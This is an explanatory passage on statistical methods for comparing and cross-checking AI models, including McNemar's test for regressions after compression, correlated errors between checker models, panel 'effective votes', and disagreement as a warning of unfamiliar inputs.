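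To find out whether a changed model is worse, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose answers flipped between right and wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 60% to 57%, with 75 losses and 45 gains. The chance of at least 75 losses among 120 flips is about 0.4%, so the decline is almost certainly real. A tester who compared 60% with 57% as if they came from separate tests would get a probability of about 9% and might dismiss the decline as noise. With enough questions, their test detected drops as small as 0.3%.

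With 60 losses and 60 gains, the same test finds no decline, but users would still get different results on 120 questions. A company whose staff have learned where the old model fails needs both Kübler and colleagues' test, which detects whether a model got worse, and Dutta and colleagues' flip rate, which measures how much it changed.

Newer studies have found flips in other settings, though the evidence varies in quality. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that 13% to 21% of responses on three bias tests flipped even where the overall measure of bias did not change significantly. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on one test both before and after compression, and their figures imply that about 45% of its answers flipped. But the test has two options per question, so a model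 guessing at random both times would flip about half its answers.

Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage to longer answers. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compressed a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 4 bits. The model's scores on four multiple-choice tests changed by less than three points, but its free text became incoherent much more often. One reply was "I'm not insinuating anyone, but I'm here to help you with your insinuations."

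A company that wants to replace a model can first run the old version twice on the same past inputs to measure how often its answers change between runs. It can then run the new version on those inputs, count the answers that got worse separately from those that got better, and apply the paired test. Someone should also read the answers that got worse, because one dangerous mistake can outweigh many small gains. Past inputs include few unfamiliar cases, so the company also has to repeat its stress tests.

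### When a second model catches an error

A second model can expose an error only if it disagrees with the first, so comparing two models gives no warning when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this shared error false agreement. They measured it for 15 open-weight models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets.

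To measure each model's judgement, the researchers asked it whether a claim was true and recorded the probability of "yes". They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal values whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares those values with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe uses logistic regression. The table compares pairs of models from one family with pairs from different families.

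| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from another family reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. When they were excluded, choosing from another family lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes.

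The main reason is that false agreement also depends on how often each model is wrong. The table uses the formula for joint failures to compare three possible checkers for a first model that is assumed to accept 20% of false claims.

| Checker's error rate | Error correlation | Both accept | Share of first model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
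| 12% | 0.36 | 7.1% | 65% |

Here the more accurate checker catches more errors than the more different one. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced text answers with mass-mean probes. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say "yes". The probes were more accurate, which explains the drop, but their errors were no less correlated than those of the text answers.

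Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer should measure a particular pair on realistic inputs before relying on it. The study tested models only on judging fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another wrote.

### Asking about a statement and its opposite

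Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, by asking each model separately about a statement and its opposite. In one example, the statements are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models each accept both, a tester knows that both have accepted the false one without having to work out which it is.

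A model can also accept the false statement and reject the true one. Its answers are then consistent, so they look just like a correct model's. The table shows the check's result when both models accept the false statement.

| First model | Second model | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | Accepts both | Both are wrong about the same statement |
| Accepts both | Accepts only the false one | The first is wrong somewhere, the second may be right |
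| Accepts only the false one | Accepts only the false one | Nothing, since both may be right |

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true statement, so the check counts 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where both accept only the false statement. The tester can report that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers alone cannot establish a higher minimum. The only certain maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same statement, which is usually far too high to be useful.

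In experiments, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset and after adjusting for the models' tendency to say "yes". For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The check works worst on models that have learned to answer opposite statements consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong. A low count may therefore mean two models share few errors, or only that they are consistent.

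The statements must also contradict each other. "The lake is in Canada" and "The lake is in the United States" can both be true of a lake on the border, so two models that accept both statements may both be correct.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. A classifier trained on examples of false agreement ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% of the time on a new one. Using both models' internal values worked no better than using one model's. Probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did best, at 90%. A developer may therefore gain more from improving a truth detector than from building a separate detector for shared mistakes.

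### Nine judges with about two votes

Some developers use a panel of models as judges and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. To estimate how much independent information the panel carried, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

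effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the number of effective votes is 9/4.13 ≈ 2.18. More judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the number cannot exceed 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, although Kohli needed the human labels to know which judge was best. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and left the panel with 1.94 effective votes. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either and gave 1.93 effective votes.

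The panel might look better on other items. A third of these came from those on which people disagreed most, so some "errors" are defensible readings. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains 6.8% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. That estimate is probably too low, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy can be hard for every model.

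*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product descriptions, and got about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still beat each of its members, so voting can help even with few effective votes, but a 21 to 0 verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Disagreement as a warning

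Kohli's panel was more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. The majority vote was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented. The judges disagreed on 681 items, or 68% of the total, and these included about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors. Someone who reviewed every disputed item would therefore have seen 90% of the errors, but not the 29 that all nine judges made.

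Disagreement between systems can also be a sign that inputs have become unfamiliar. In a study by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of one image classifier disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those showing objects in unusual settings. If two copies that normally disagree on 16% of photographs disagree on 250 of the next 1,000, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company could detect this increase without knowing the right label for any photograph.

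Disagreement between copies is a much weaker signal for a single photograph. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the copies disagree on 51% of those and 16% of the rest, only about 3% of all disagreements involve an unfamiliar input. Copies can also agree on a wrong answer. Lightly trained copies of one pretrained model may keep agreeing on shifted inputs while their accuracy falls, and the alarm would then miss the drop.

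### Training models to rely on different features

Developers can make disagreement more informative by training models to use different cues. Teney and colleagues do this by looking at each model's gradient, which records how its output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. For every pair of models, they add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = cos²(angle between the two gradients)

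The penalty is 1 when two models respond to exactly the same changes, and 0 when their gradients are at right angles. A second penalty steers the models away from meaningless pixel patterns. It requires unlabelled images, ideally including the kinds the model will be used on.

Two models trained in the ordinary way on the photographs of birds in the countryside and cars in streets might both rely on the background. If the penalty is added, one may rely on the background and the other on shape. They would still agree on all the training photographs but would disagree about a pigeon on a pavement, so that photograph could be passed to a person to check.

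A majority vote among such models would work poorly, because two that rely on the background would outvote one that relies on shape. The developer has to choose which model to trust, but all of them score about the same on the ordinary test. Teney and colleagues therefore require outside information to make the choice, such as a labelled set of unfamiliar images or an expert's knowledge that the task depends on shape.
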